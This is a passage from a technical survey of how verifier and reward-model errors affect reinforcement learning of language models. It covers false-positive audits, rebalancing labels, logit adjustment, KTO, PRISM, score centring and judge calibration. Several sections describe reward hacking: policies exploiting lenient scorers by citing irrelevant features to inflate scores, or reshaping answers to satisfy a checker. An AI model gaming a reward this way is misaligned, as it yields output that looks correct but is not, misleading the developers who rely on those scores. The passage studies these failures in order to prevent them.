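An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests found that 48% were wrong, while the rest had failed for reasons such as faulty tests. The policy did not learn to write more wrong programs, as the share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and the 55 wrong programs that Zhang found for the most affected task were all different. This fits the filtering account, in which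 training preserves the initial mix of accepted responses.

Both versions also improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out tasks from the same source, which left little gain for the errors to reduce. A loss of 0.74 points, at the edge of the interval, would be more than a quarter of that gain. The result is weak evidence about larger models or much longer training, although doubling the number of steps did not increase false positives.

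Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies, collected up to September 2026, and explain the disagreements among them by the difference between random and learnable errors. They say that random errors mostly slow learning, errors the policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse, and repeated errors it can't exploit do limited or gradual damage. The cases below come from their survey.

| Kind of error | What happened |
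|---|---|
| Random, on 40% of questions | Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with correct rewards |
| Random, on 30% of questions | Llama-3.1-8B collapsed |
| Repeated: a model's own wrong answers used as the reference | Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 9.0 points when every reference was wrong |
| Learnable: errors of a yes/no judge | 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed |
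| Learnable: errors of a process reward model | Accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71.1% to 31.2% |

This distinction explains much of the conflict. When errors are random, good responses still earn a higher average reward, so a policy can tolerate many errors. A judge with a weakness that the policy can learn to exploit may reward some bad responses more than good ones, even if it makes few mistakes overall. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports both cases, with small losses from random reversals and a decline under the 4-billion-parameter judge. Zhang's programs belong to the third kind, because the tests repeated the same mistakes but the policy found no general way to exploit them.

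However, this explanation is partly circular, because researchers often find out that a policy can learn an error by watching it do so. Five of the ten runs with the same yes/no judge did not collapse. To predict the outcome, a developer would need to measure beforehand how often the policy produces the rewarded feature and how much extra reward that feature brings, as *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* did in its controlled tests. Even then, a rare feature could spread if the policy happened to find it.

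Some results don't match the predictions based on J. Reversing 30% of verdicts leaves a J of 0.4, which should only have slowed Llama-3.1-8B's learning. Random rewards, with a J of zero, improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause. The model may have already seen the test problems, since it could reconstruct more than half of them from the first 60% of each. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so this problem could affect much of the evidence.

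The split also leaves open whether random false positives are worse than random false negatives. Gupta and Joshi say they are worse at equal J, but cite only Rad and colleagues. False positives are more clearly worse when the errors are learnable, because a policy can learn to produce whatever earns an undeserved reward. A false negative can train the policy to avoid correct responses of the rejected kind, but this may be harmless if another correct response passes. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that changed the language or format of their answers to satisfy an overly strict checker.

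### An experiment with exact scores

To find which accepted answers are wrong, a developer needs some source of truth besides the training records. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that the records alone aren't enough, even when they include every prompt, response, verdict and gradient. Two policies that produce the same responses and get the same verdicts have identical records, even if all the accepted answers are right in one case and many are wrong in the other.

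*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task for which correct explanations can be computed. A program allows or blocks an action on the basis of ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter language model, must explain each decision by citing the features that mattered. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the researchers could compute every smallest set of features that was enough to determine each decision. Each explanation's score combines the share of its cited features that mattered with the share of a sufficient set that it included.

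They then trained the policy for 150 steps with various faulty scorers, while the exact scorer recorded the true quality of every response. Before training, the true quality was 0.731. The results below are for programs the policy had not seen in training. Where there are two numbers, they come from two runs.

| Scorer used in training | True quality after training | Steps without a signal |
|---|---|---|
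| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| No penalty for irrelevant features | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 | 137 |
| 15% random errors in reading each feature | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
| LLM judge | 0.865 | 26 |
| Uses an outdated version of the program | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |

The scorer that did not penalise irrelevant features was optimistic, meaning it tended to score explanations above their true quality. In the first run with it, the policy's score reached 0.940 while true quality fell to 0.667. The policy had learned to cite more features, and in one late explanation it cited eight when three determined the decision. Another optimistic scorer, which checked only whether the explanation included the relevant features, gave a score of 0.974 when true quality was 0.692.

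The scorer that checked only the decision failed in a different way. Nearly every response named the right decision and so got full marks. In 137 of the 150 steps, the responses within every group tied, leaving no training signal. This scorer accepted many bad explanations but did not reward them more than good ones, and true quality changed little.

A judge can inflate the average score without doing much harm to training. The LLM judge scored the policy's first explanations 0.884 on average, when the true average was 0.731, but it mostly ranked them correctly. Training with it worked about as well as training with the exact scorer. The scorer based on an outdated program also did little harm, although its scores were more than 0.3 too low.

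Before training, the researchers measured how often each scorer gave the worse of two explanations the higher score, counting each tie as half. The rate was 50%, no better than chance, for the scorer that checked only the decision, and 21% for the one that ignored irrelevant features. The LLM judge's rate, measured on a different sample, was 9%. This rate, the direction of a scorer's bias, and the share of steps with a signal together predicted the type of failure better than the average error in the scores did.

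Random errors also did harm. When each feature had a 15% chance of being misread, about 80% of responses had at least one feature misread, and the policy ended up worse than it started. The loss compared with exact training was about 0.2, similar to the loss with the optimistic scorer. Arunkumar and colleagues nevertheless estimate that optimistic scorers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3), after adjusting for how often each ranked explanations wrongly and how many steps had a signal. They fitted this relationship after the runs, using only 13 of them.

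The main result had the same direction but was smaller in ten further runs with different software and two small models. Ignoring irrelevant features reduced true quality in every run, by more than two standard errors in seven. The losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference. The LLM judge was tested in only one run, no model had more than about 4 billion parameters, and the task was unusually narrow.

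The researchers also tested the trained policies on real access rules. The policy that had learned to cite too many features still did so, and only 70% of the features it cited were relevant. Yet it had the highest overall score of any policy, 0.779, because it earned so much credit on these rules for including the relevant features.

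## Rebalancing the training data and the loss

Mostly positive training labels can raise a scorer's outputs. Developers can try to prevent this during training by changing which examples the scorer learns from or how much each example counts. With a large pointwise scorer, the usual methods mostly subtract a constant from the log-odds of every response. This removes an offset, but it lowers a high false positive rate only to the extent that the offset causes it.

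### Subtracting the base rate during training

Suppose 800 of 1,000 training responses have the label "good", so the base rate π is 0.8. The simplest correction is to discard surplus positives. The developer keeps every bad response and a random share of the good ones:

share of good responses kept = (1 − π) / π

Here the share is a quarter, which leaves 200 responses of each kind.

A developer can also keep all the data and weight each class by the inverse of its frequency. If π is the fraction of labels that are good and p is the model's predicted probability of a good label, the loss is −(1/π) log p for a good label and −(1/(1 − π)) log(1 − p) for a bad one. When 80% of the labels are good, each good label has a weight of 1.25 and each bad label a weight of 5.

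To see the effect, take a group of responses that look alike to the scorer, a share q of which are good. If good labels have weight w₁ and bad labels have weight w₀, the group's average loss is lowest when

log-odds of the score = log-odds of q + log(w₁ / w₀)

The last term is log(1.25 / 5), or −1.39, which cancels the 1.39 that a base rate of 80% adds. Discarding three-quarters of the good responses has the same effect, because it gives good responses a quarter of the weight of bad ones.

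This term is the same for every response, and a network can produce it by changing one number, the intercept of its final layer. A model flexible enough to fit the original labels can therefore fit the reweighted ones by lowering its intercept alone. It still ranks the responses in the same order, and its J at the best pass mark doesn't change. A small model that can't fit all the labels may change more than its intercept, because the weights affect which mistakes it avoids.

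Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, instead add the base rate to the model's output during training. Their method handles any number of classes. With two, where s is the log-odds that the scorer will later report, it becomes

p = σ(s + τ log(π / (1 − π)))

The developer trains with the ordinary cross-entropy loss on p, then uses s alone. With τ = 1, a response with s = 0 gets p = 0.8, so its loss is 0.22 if it is labeled good and 1.61 if it is labeled bad. Because the added term accounts for the surplus of positive labels, s only has to reflect the evidence.

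Subtracting the same term from an ordinary scorer's log-odds after training has the same aim. Menon and colleagues expect the two versions to give the same result when the loss is convex, but a neural network may reach a different solution if the term is included during training. They also recommend tuning τ, because networks are often poorly calibrated. If all of a network's log-odds are twice as large as they should be, the base rate's contribution is doubled too, so τ should be 2.

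The method minimises the average of the error rates on the two classes, which equals (1 − J) / 2. With a well-fitted scorer, a pass mark of s = 0 therefore gives the highest possible J. This pass mark gives the fewest total errors only if half of the responses being graded are good.

Applying two of these corrections at once overcorrects. Balanced data have already removed the base-rate term, so also subtracting 1.39 would make the scorer behave as if only 20% of responses were good. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) combined balanced sampling with logit adjustment for image classification. Accuracy on the common classes was 48.7%, compared with 64.3% for balanced sampling alone and 62.4% for logit adjustment alone. Overall accuracy was also lower than with either correction alone.

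### What it costs

Discarding 600 good responses throws away information about what good responses look like. If scores vary equally within each class, the variance of the estimated difference between the class averages is proportional to

1 / (number of good responses) + 1 / (number of bad responses)

The variance rises from 0.00625 to 0.01, or by 60%. With 95% positive labels, only 100 of the 1,000 responses would be left and the variance would rise by 90%. The variance can never double, because the scarce bad responses already account for most of it.

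Weighting keeps all the responses but gives some more influence than others. The effective sample size, a common measure of this effect, is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For inverse-frequency weights, it equals 4π(1 − π) times the number of responses, where π is the base rate. With 1,000 responses, that is 640 at a base rate of 80% and 190 at 95%. Weighting also increases the effect of labelling mistakes in the rarer class. At the 80% base rate, if 16 of the 200 responses labelled "bad" are actually good, they make up 1.6% of the original training set but 4% of the total weight afterwards.

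Menon and colleagues point out that loss weights may have almost no effect on a network that fits every training label perfectly. The network's loss is zero whatever the weights are, so changing them doesn't reliably move even the intercept.

None of these corrections adds new examples of bad responses. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) notes that logit adjustment assumes each class looks the same in training and in use, an assumption less likely to hold for a class with little data. Two hundred bad responses, for example, may leave out many of the ways a response can go wrong.

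### Separate weights in KTO

KTO, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a policy directly on responses marked good or bad, without a separate scorer. Let r be the log-probability of a response under the policy minus its log-probability under the starting model, and let z be a baseline that estimates the KL divergence between the two. The losses are

good response: λ_good × [1 − σ(β(r − z))]

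bad response: λ_bad × [1 − σ(β(z − r))]

where β controls how quickly the loss levels off. The two weights, λ_good and λ_bad, let a developer compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples.

They do more than move an intercept. If people approve of a response a share q of the time, the two losses pull its probability in opposite directions, and the upward pull is stronger when

q > λ_bad / (λ_good + λ_bad)

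The weights λ_good and λ_bad set the approval rate above which training reinforces a policy's response. With equal weights, this threshold is 0.5. If 80% of all labels are positive, training reinforces a response that people approve of only 60% of the time, even though that is well below average. Making λ_bad four times λ_good raises the threshold to 0.8. The developer has to choose the threshold before training, because there is no score afterwards from which to subtract an offset.

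### NVIDIA's test of balanced labels

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested in *RLBFF* whether a moderate surplus of positive labels matters. Their reward model, developed at NVIDIA, judges whether a response satisfies a stated principle, such as accuracy or clarity. The labels came from written human feedback on responses to 40,821 prompts. A language model extracted the principles mentioned in each piece of feedback and recorded whether the response met them. After the researchers dropped the "partially" verdicts, 64.6% of the rest were "Yes", which adds 0.60 to the log-odds of "Yes". They then kept only principles that every annotator mentioned in similar terms, which left about 33,000 examples.

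They trained Llama 3.3 70B to answer "Yes" or "No" and used the log-odds of "Yes" as the reward. They argue that an imbalance like this one mostly shifts all rewards by about the same amount, and that GRPO removes the shift by subtracting the group mean.

The base-rate formula supports them, and even implies that the shift is constant at any imbalance, provided the scorer has learned its labels well. The shift can differ between principles, but it still cancels because each GRPO group is about one prompt and one principle. The one exception is a version that Wang and colleagues also trained, which reasons before answering. They set its reward to −50 whenever "Yes" or "No" was missing from the 20 most likely tokens. If a strong bias towards "Yes" pushed "No" off that list, a response that almost certainly satisfied the principle would get the penalty, and subtracting the group mean wouldn't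 correct this.

To test the effect of balance, they randomly discarded examples with the more common answer until each principle had equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" labels.

| | Original labels | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | about 33,000 | about 16,000 |
| RM-Bench, overall | 83.6 | 81.5 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 85.3 | 80.4 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 81.9 | 78.5 |
| RM-Bench, code | 70.4 | 70.6 |
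| RM-Bench, safety | 96.9 | 96.6 |
| JudgeBench, overall | 76.3 | 76.3 |

They conclude that the imbalance does not substantially affect performance. But balancing also halved the data, so the test can't separate the effects of the two changes. Another of their experiments suggests that the loss of data could explain the lower RM-Bench score. A stricter rule for matching the annotators' principles left 11,000 examples, which they did not balance. The resulting model scored 81.9 on RM-Bench but only 73.7 on JudgeBench. Training on a random 16,000 examples with the original balance would have been a better control.

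The benchmarks are also a poor test of whether balancing works. Both test whether the better of two responses gets the higher score, so an offset that shifts both scores equally doesn't affect the result. Balancing could have stopped many bad responses from wrongly passing a fixed threshold without changing the results on either benchmark.

Balancing each principle separately discarded more examples than balancing the set as a whole, which would have kept about 23,000 if 64.6% of the final 33,000 labels were still "Yes". The reward model was still useful despite the imbalance. When Wang and colleagues used the reasoning version to train Qwen3-32B with GRPO, the policy's score on Arena Hard v2, a test of difficult user requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6. They did not run the same training with a balanced reward model.

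### Matched comparisons and harder negatives

PRISM, Agrawal and colleagues' proposed method for process reward models, replaces single labels with comparisons between two possible next steps in the same partial solution. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss and treats the correct step as the preferred one.

PRM800K, whose labels are mostly positive, supplied about 26,000 such pairs. To get harder negatives without new human labels, the researchers also treated later steps from the same solution as wrong continuations of an earlier point, which raised the total to about 220,000 pairs. Such a step may be true but come too early, like stating the answer to a quadratic equation before simplifying it. Training began with pairs that the scorer already separated by a wide margin and moved on to closer ones.

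They started from Qwen-PRM-7B, the lenient Qwen model, and tested several versions on PRMBench.

| Further training | False positive rate | False negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% | 0.26 |
| Comparisons, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% | 0.32 |
| Comparisons, 12,000 pairs, easy to hard | 60.6% | 7.2% | 0.32 |
| Single labels, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% | 0.27 |
| PRISM (comparisons, 132,000 pairs, easy to hard) | 47.1% | 12.7% | 0.40 |

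The order of training made little difference with 12,000 pairs. The extra pairs did little to reduce false positives when the scorer learned from them as single labels, so the large fall seems to depend on both the comparisons and the extra data.

Most of the improvement in J could have come from a stricter pass mark, without any retraining. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, the average scores of correct and wrong steps are about 1.2 standard deviations apart both before and after training, so the rise in J alone doesn't show that PRISM separates them better. Raising the original scorer's pass mark until it accepted 87.3% of correct steps, the same share as PRISM, would have cut its false positive rate to about 49%.

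Agrawal and colleagues apply a comparison loss to scores between 0 and 1 instead of to log-odds, so the loss can lower the general level of the scores. Two steps with log-odds of 3 and 2 have scores 0.07 apart. Subtracting 2.5 from both log-odds widens that gap to 0.24, which reduces the loss even though the log-odds still differ by 1. The loss therefore pulls high scores down towards 0.5.

The weak result for single labels is harder to explain, because the pairs contained equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, and training on them should have removed most of the offset. The reason may be that the researchers discarded any pair that the scorer ranked the wrong way round, which they considered too difficult to learn from. In 75,000 of the remaining 132,000 pairs, the scores were at least 0.5 apart, so the wrong step already scored 0.5 or less. The training set therefore left out many of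 the wrong steps that the scorer most overrated.

Results on other tests were mixed. Agrawal and colleagues plotted the error rates at a range of pass marks and found a better trade-off with PRISM than with the original scorer, which simply shifting the scores could not produce. On ProcessBench, however, PRISM caught more faulty solutions but wrongly rejected more correct ones. Its combined score rose by 0.6 points on grade-school problems and fell by 0.2 to 1.9 points on the three harder sets. Applying the method to another process reward model, ReasonEval-7B, had an effect that a stricter pass mark would also produce. Between the first and last rounds of training, false positives fell from 78.8% to 61.7%, while false negatives rose from 4.2% to 13.6%.

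PRISM improved best-of-N and guided search, in which the scorer helps choose each step as the policy writes. Part of the improvement may also come from the lower scores, because the final answer was the one whose solutions had the highest total score. Suppose three solutions with a wrong answer score 0.80 each and two with the right answer score 0.95 each. The wrong answer wins by 2.40 to 1.90. If the log-odds of every score fall by 2, the scores become 0.35 and 0.72, and the right answer wins by 1.44 to 1.05.

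### Training a policy with the corrected scorer

Agrawal and colleagues also used each scorer as the reward for training Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO. The model trained with PRISM reached 42.5% accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school problems, compared with 31.2% for the one trained with the original scorer. On MATH-500, the figures were 15.8% and 14.2%. The PRISM-trained model did slightly worse on Minerva and OlympiadBench.

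These gains look much smaller when compared with the results of a policy trained on checked answers. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports a run that used the original process reward model as the reward and scored the same as PRISM's baseline on all six benchmarks. The paper also reports training the same policy with other rewards.

| Reward used in training | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
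| Original process reward model | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| PRISM | 42.5% | 15.8% |
| Answer checker | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| Answer checker, or the original process reward model if every answer in a group fails | 71.0% | 39.6% |

Gupta and Joshi list the GSM8K result as a fall from 71.1% to 31.2%. Both figures are from trained policies, and neither study includes the untrained policy's score.

Both process-reward runs probably made the policy worse. With the answer checker, the share of MATH training problems on which every sampled answer failed fell only from 45.6% to 39.9% in one pass through the data. If training with correct rewards changed the policy that little, the policy is unlikely to have started below 42.5% on GSM8K and risen to 71.1%. If so, PRISM reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

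Much of the remaining damage seems to come from scorer errors that the policy learned to exploit. On difficult problems, the policy trained on the original scorer averaged 0.51 from that scorer but 0.03 from Math-Shepherd, a different process reward model. The *VeriGate* policy, which used process scores only when all of a group's answers failed, averaged 0.20 from the original scorer and 0.14 from Math-Shepherd. Both policies solved about the same small share of these problems. Correcting the base rate doesn't remove such errors. The harm may also depend on the policy, since a 7-billion-parameter policy reached 92.0% on GSM8K when trained on the original scorer, compared with 92.3% when trained with the answer checker.

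### A judge that answered "False" to everything

Imbalance can do more harm when developers train a judge by reinforcement learning, because the reward usually depends on whether the verdict is correct, not on how well the judge estimates a probability. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a critique of a mathematical solution and end with "True" or "False", and rewarded it when the verdict was correct. About 75% of the solutions in one training set were wrong, and the model quickly drifted towards answering "False" to everything. Sampling right and wrong solutions in equal numbers solved the problem.

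On this data, a judge that always answers "False" is right 75% of the time, so it earns an average reward of 0.75. A judge that correctly judges 70% of the good solutions and 70% of the bad ones earns only 0.70, although its J is 0.4 and the constant judge's is 0. On balanced data, the informative judge still earns 0.70, but the constant one earns 0.50. Cross-entropy doesn't create this incentive to always answer "False", because it rewards the judge for matching the share of good solutions among similar ones.

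The collapse is also hard to reverse. Yang and colleagues sampled 16 critiques of each solution and compared their rewards. If the chance of "True" has fallen to 1%, all 16 verdicts will be "False" in 85% of groups, which then provide no training signal.

Giving larger rewards for correct verdicts on the rarer class would not help in standard GRPO. All the critiques in a group concern the same solution, so the weight multiplies every reward in the group by the same number, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. Yang and colleagues removed that division, so weights could have worked for them, but balanced sampling works with or without the division.

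They also restricted their final training data to problems on which fewer than 60% of the solutions were correct, though they credit the balanced sampling with preventing the collapse. By the same arithmetic, a judge trained on mostly good solutions could learn to approve everything. They used the finished judge to weight votes among 16 solutions. With the 1.5-billion-parameter models, accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 58.2%, compared with 55.7% for a simple majority vote and 55.5% for the judge before reinforcement learning.

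### When rebalancing is worth doing

Balanced sampling is a sensible default for judges trained by reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong verdicts. It helps a large pointwise scorer little if the policy's training only compares log-odds between responses to the same prompt. If the scorer needs an accurate pass mark, correcting the scores after training removes the same constant that balancing would, and keeps all the data.

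Rebalancing makes more sense when labels are plentiful and computing power is the limit. When Meta raised the share of hearts in its million training examples from 0.1% to 10%, its reward model had about 100,000 hearts to learn from instead of about 1,000, for the same amount of computation. By the variance formula above, this reduces the variance of the estimated difference between the two classes by a factor of about 90.

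Balancing the data can also make a scorer less likely to base its scores on the type of request instead of the answer. In the earlier example, users approved of 90% of role-play answers and 60% of image answers. If the two types are equally common, discarding positives at random until the whole set is balanced leaves approval rates of 75% and 33%, so the type still predicts the label. Balancing each type separately makes both rates 50%, so the type alone no longer predicts the label. The NVIDIA test shows how much data this can remove.

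When good and bad responses overlap in score, new examples of bad responses help more than extra weight on the old ones. In the set of 800 good and 200 bad responses, labelling another 200 bad ones would cut the variance by 40%, while discarding 600 good ones would raise it by 60%. The new examples should include bad responses that the current scorer rates as good, since those are the errors that training still has to correct.

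## Shifting, centring and normalising the scores

Developers can also correct scores directly, either by adjusting them after training or by adding a term to the training loss. None of the methods below needs new human labels. Most change the level or spacing of the scores but not the ranking of responses to the same prompt.

### Setting the zero point

A pairwise scorer has no natural zero, so a developer who wants one has to choose it. The simplest way is to score a set of reference responses, such as answers written by people, and subtract their average:

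new score = score − average score of the reference responses

In 2022, OpenAI shifted the scores for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, so that its labellers' own answers averaged zero before reinforcement learning. A positive score then means that a response scored above the average for those answers. This removes an offset shared by all prompts, but if the scorer gives responses to one prompt 3 points more than equally good responses to another, that gap remains.

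The reference set should be large, because any error in the reference score carries over to every score it is subtracted from. If errors are independent and equally large, subtracting one reference score doubles the variance of a new response's score, while subtracting the average of 50 adds only 2%. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) compares fixing one item's score at zero with making all the scores sum to zero. Both give the same predicted preferences, but the sum-to-zero rule gives the smallest total variance in the estimated scores.

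A penalty in the training loss can also centre the scores. *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) notes that a penalty on the squared sum of the scores vanishes whenever they sum to zero. Subtracting their mean from every score makes them sum to zero without changing the Bradley–Terry loss. So if every item has its own freely adjustable score, the penalty makes the mean score zero without changing the differences between scores.

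Penalising the sum of the squared scores does more. For one pair,

s(chosen)² + s(rejected)² = ½ × (sum of the scores)² + ½ × (difference between the scores)²

Scores of 6 and 4 have a penalty of 52, of which 50 comes from their level and 2 from the gap between them. Shifting them to 1 and −1 removes the 50, but only a smaller gap would reduce the remaining 2. This penalty therefore pulls the scores for each prompt towards zero and discourages large differences between them.

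Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, used this penalty when training reward models on mathematical web pages. The models were trained to score a passage's real continuation above continuations of other passages. The average gain on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, was 7.7 points with the penalty and 6.4 without it. The difference was clearer in best-of-N on grade-school mathematics. With the penalty, accuracy rose with the number of samples and then levelled off. Without it, accuracy peaked early and eventually fell below that of random choice. Since offsets don't affect best-of-N, a better zero point can't explain this difference. The penalty must have changed which responses scored highest, perhaps by preventing a few extreme scores.

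### Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, penalise the squared average score of each training batch:

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + c × (average of all chosen and rejected scores in the batch)²

They explain its effect as a penalty on extreme scores, but their formula doesn't quite support this. It pushes every score in a batch in the same direction by the same amount, in proportion to the batch average. It can still reduce differences in level between prompts, because batches are random. For batches of n pairs, the penalty averages

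(overall average score)² + (variance of the pairs' average scores) / n

so the scorer can lower it by giving different prompts more similar average scores. Nothing in the formula directly limits the gap between a chosen response and a rejected one.

One study trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model with several penalty weights and tested it on RM-Bench. The worse response has the more elaborate style in the benchmark's hard pairs, and the better response has it in the easy pairs.

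| Penalty weight c | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The penalised scorers seem to have relied less on style, but they did not rank more pairs correctly overall. Hong and colleagues then trained a small policy using the scorer with the middle setting. Its responses were 39% shorter than those of a policy trained with the unpenalised scorer, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 9.0%, compared with 8.4%. The training method, RLOO, subtracts the average score of the other responses to the same prompt, so any offset shared by those responses cancels, and the change must have come from how the scorer ranked or spaced them. The unpenalised scorer was another team's released model, so other differences in training may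 also have contributed.

### The shift in Binary Classifier Optimization

Binary Classifier Optimization, which Jung and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a policy directly on responses marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Let r be the same difference in log-probability between the policy and the starting model as in KTO, multiplied by a constant. The method subtracts a shift δ from r before calculating the loss:

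liked response: −log σ(r − δ)

disliked response: −log σ(δ − r)

δ = ½ × (average r of liked responses + average r of disliked responses)

The shift brings this loss closer to the pairwise loss, −log σ(r(liked) − r(disliked)). For any liked and disliked response, the two losses above add up to more than the pairwise loss, and the excess is smallest when δ is halfway between the two values of r. Suppose r is 5 for the liked response and 4 for the disliked one, which makes the pairwise loss 0.31. Without a shift, the separate losses add up to 4.02, nearly all of it from the disliked response, so training would lower that response's probability and hardly raise the other's. With δ = 4.5, they add up to 0.95, and training would raise the liked response's probability as strongly as it lowers the disliked one's.

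δ is the average of the two groups' means, so a majority of positive labels doesn't raise it by itself. But if liked responses outnumber disliked ones, they still have more influence on training unless the developer also weights the two losses. Responses that users liked by mistake also still count as liked.

### Offsets that depend on length or on the author

An offset can reorder the responses to a prompt if it differs between them. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, used this to correct reward models that favour long answers. Their method needs only the scores and lengths of many responses:

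corrected score = score − average score of responses of similar length

Suppose responses of about 500 characters score 1.0 on average and those of about 2,000 characters score 2.5. Subtracting these averages would change a short answer's score from 1.8 to 0.8 and a long one's from 2.3 to −0.2, so the short one would rank higher. A more refined version fits a smooth curve of score against length, giving nearby lengths more weight. It raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

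The method assumes that, on average, true quality doesn't depend on length. If 1.2 of the 1.5 points between short and long answers reflected real quality, the bias would be only 0.3 points. The long answer should then win 2.0 to 1.8, and the correction would have reversed a correct ranking. It's impossible to tell from the scores alone how much of the gap is bias. The correction also makes the average score zero at every length, whether most of the responses are good or bad.

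In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) estimate an offset for the model that wrote a response. They found that reward models overrate some models, particularly ones already trained on preferences. As a standard, they use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The ratings predict how often model O should beat model R:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of R − rating of O) / 400))

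They then choose an offset Δ for model O's scores so that the average of σ(score of O + Δ − score of R) matches this rate. If O is rated 100 points below R, it should win 36% of the time. If the reward model gave O an 80% chance of winning on every prompt, Δ would be −1.96.

This offset would have no effect in ordinary reinforcement learning, because all the responses in a group come from one policy and get the same Δ. Zhu and colleagues therefore use it to relabel pairs of responses to 20,000 prompts, then train the reward model further on the new labels. The reward model isn't given the name of the model that wrote each response, so it has to learn which features the overrated model's answers share.

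Across five reward models, the average RM-Bench score rose by 0.74 points. Further training on the uncorrected labels raised it by only about 0.1, so most of the gain came from the offset. The reward model that most overrated the chosen model, Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, gained 1.6 points, while the least biased one lost 0.3. CHARM needs no new labels but depends on many existing human votes. It corrects only an average, so it can't show which of the chosen model's answers the reward model overrated.

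*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) extends this approach to LLM judges by treating a bias as poor calibration within a group of comparisons, such as those where one answer is much longer than the other.

### Replacing scores with ranks

GRPO already removes each prompt's offset and usually puts prompts on a similar scale. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, go further and replace each score with its rank among reference responses. They sample K responses to the prompt from the starting model, score them and calculate

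rank = share of reference responses that score lower + ½ × share that tie

If a new response scores higher than 90 of 100 reference responses and ties with none, its rank is 0.90, whether its score is 4 or 0.4. Ranks don't change when all the scores are shifted or rescaled, or when the gaps between them narrow as probabilities approach 1. The reference responses can be sampled before training, so the method takes less compute than sampling extra responses at every step.

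With K = 100, there is at least a 95% chance that no response's estimated rank is off by more than 0.14. All responses that beat all 100 references get a rank of 1, so the method can't distinguish between them. Ranks also don't measure absolute quality. The starting model's responses have an average rank of 0.5 both on a prompt it always answers well and on one it always answers badly.

Ranking doesn't help with a yes/no judge. If 88 of the 100 reference responses pass, a new response that passes has a rank of 0.12 + 0.88/2 = 0.56, and one that fails has a rank of 0.12/2 = 0.06. The gap is 0.5 at any pass rate, so ranking only halves the 0/1 verdicts and adds an offset that depends on the prompt's pass rate.

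Balashankar and colleagues tested ranks with a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model. Ranks gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than other methods designed to maximise win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a similar trade-off for summaries. Ranks performed about as well as GRPO. The study used a larger reward model to determine wins, and that model agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time.

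The researchers also adapted the reward for policies meant for later use with best-of-N. For best-of-4, they used exp(10 × rank), which makes a rise in rank from 0.9 to 1.0 count 55 times as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.6. This improved the best-of-4 win rate over the best competing method by up to 3% for helpfulness and up to 8% for summaries. The exponential doesn't change the order of the scores, so rescaling can affect what a policy learns even when the order stays the same.

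### Correcting the probabilities of "Yes" and "No"

A prompted judge may lean towards "Yes" whatever it is grading. Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, estimates this lean by replacing the input with something that has no content, such as "N/A". For a yes/no judge,

corrected log-odds = log-odds for the response − log-odds for the empty input

If the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70 for "N/A" and 0.80 for a real response, the odds are 2.33 and 4. Dividing 4 by 2.33 gives corrected odds of 1.71, which is a probability of 0.63.

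An empty response isn't neutral when judging quality, because a sensible judge should reject "N/A". If the judge gave "Yes" a probability of only 0.10 for "N/A", the correction would raise the probability of "Yes" for the real response from 0.80 to 0.97, making a lenient judge more lenient.

Batch calibration, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids this by using the judge's average probabilities on a batch of real inputs as the baseline. With two possible answers, the corrected verdict is "Yes" only if the probability of "Yes" is above the batch average. If the average is 0.85, a response with a probability of 0.80 gets a "No".

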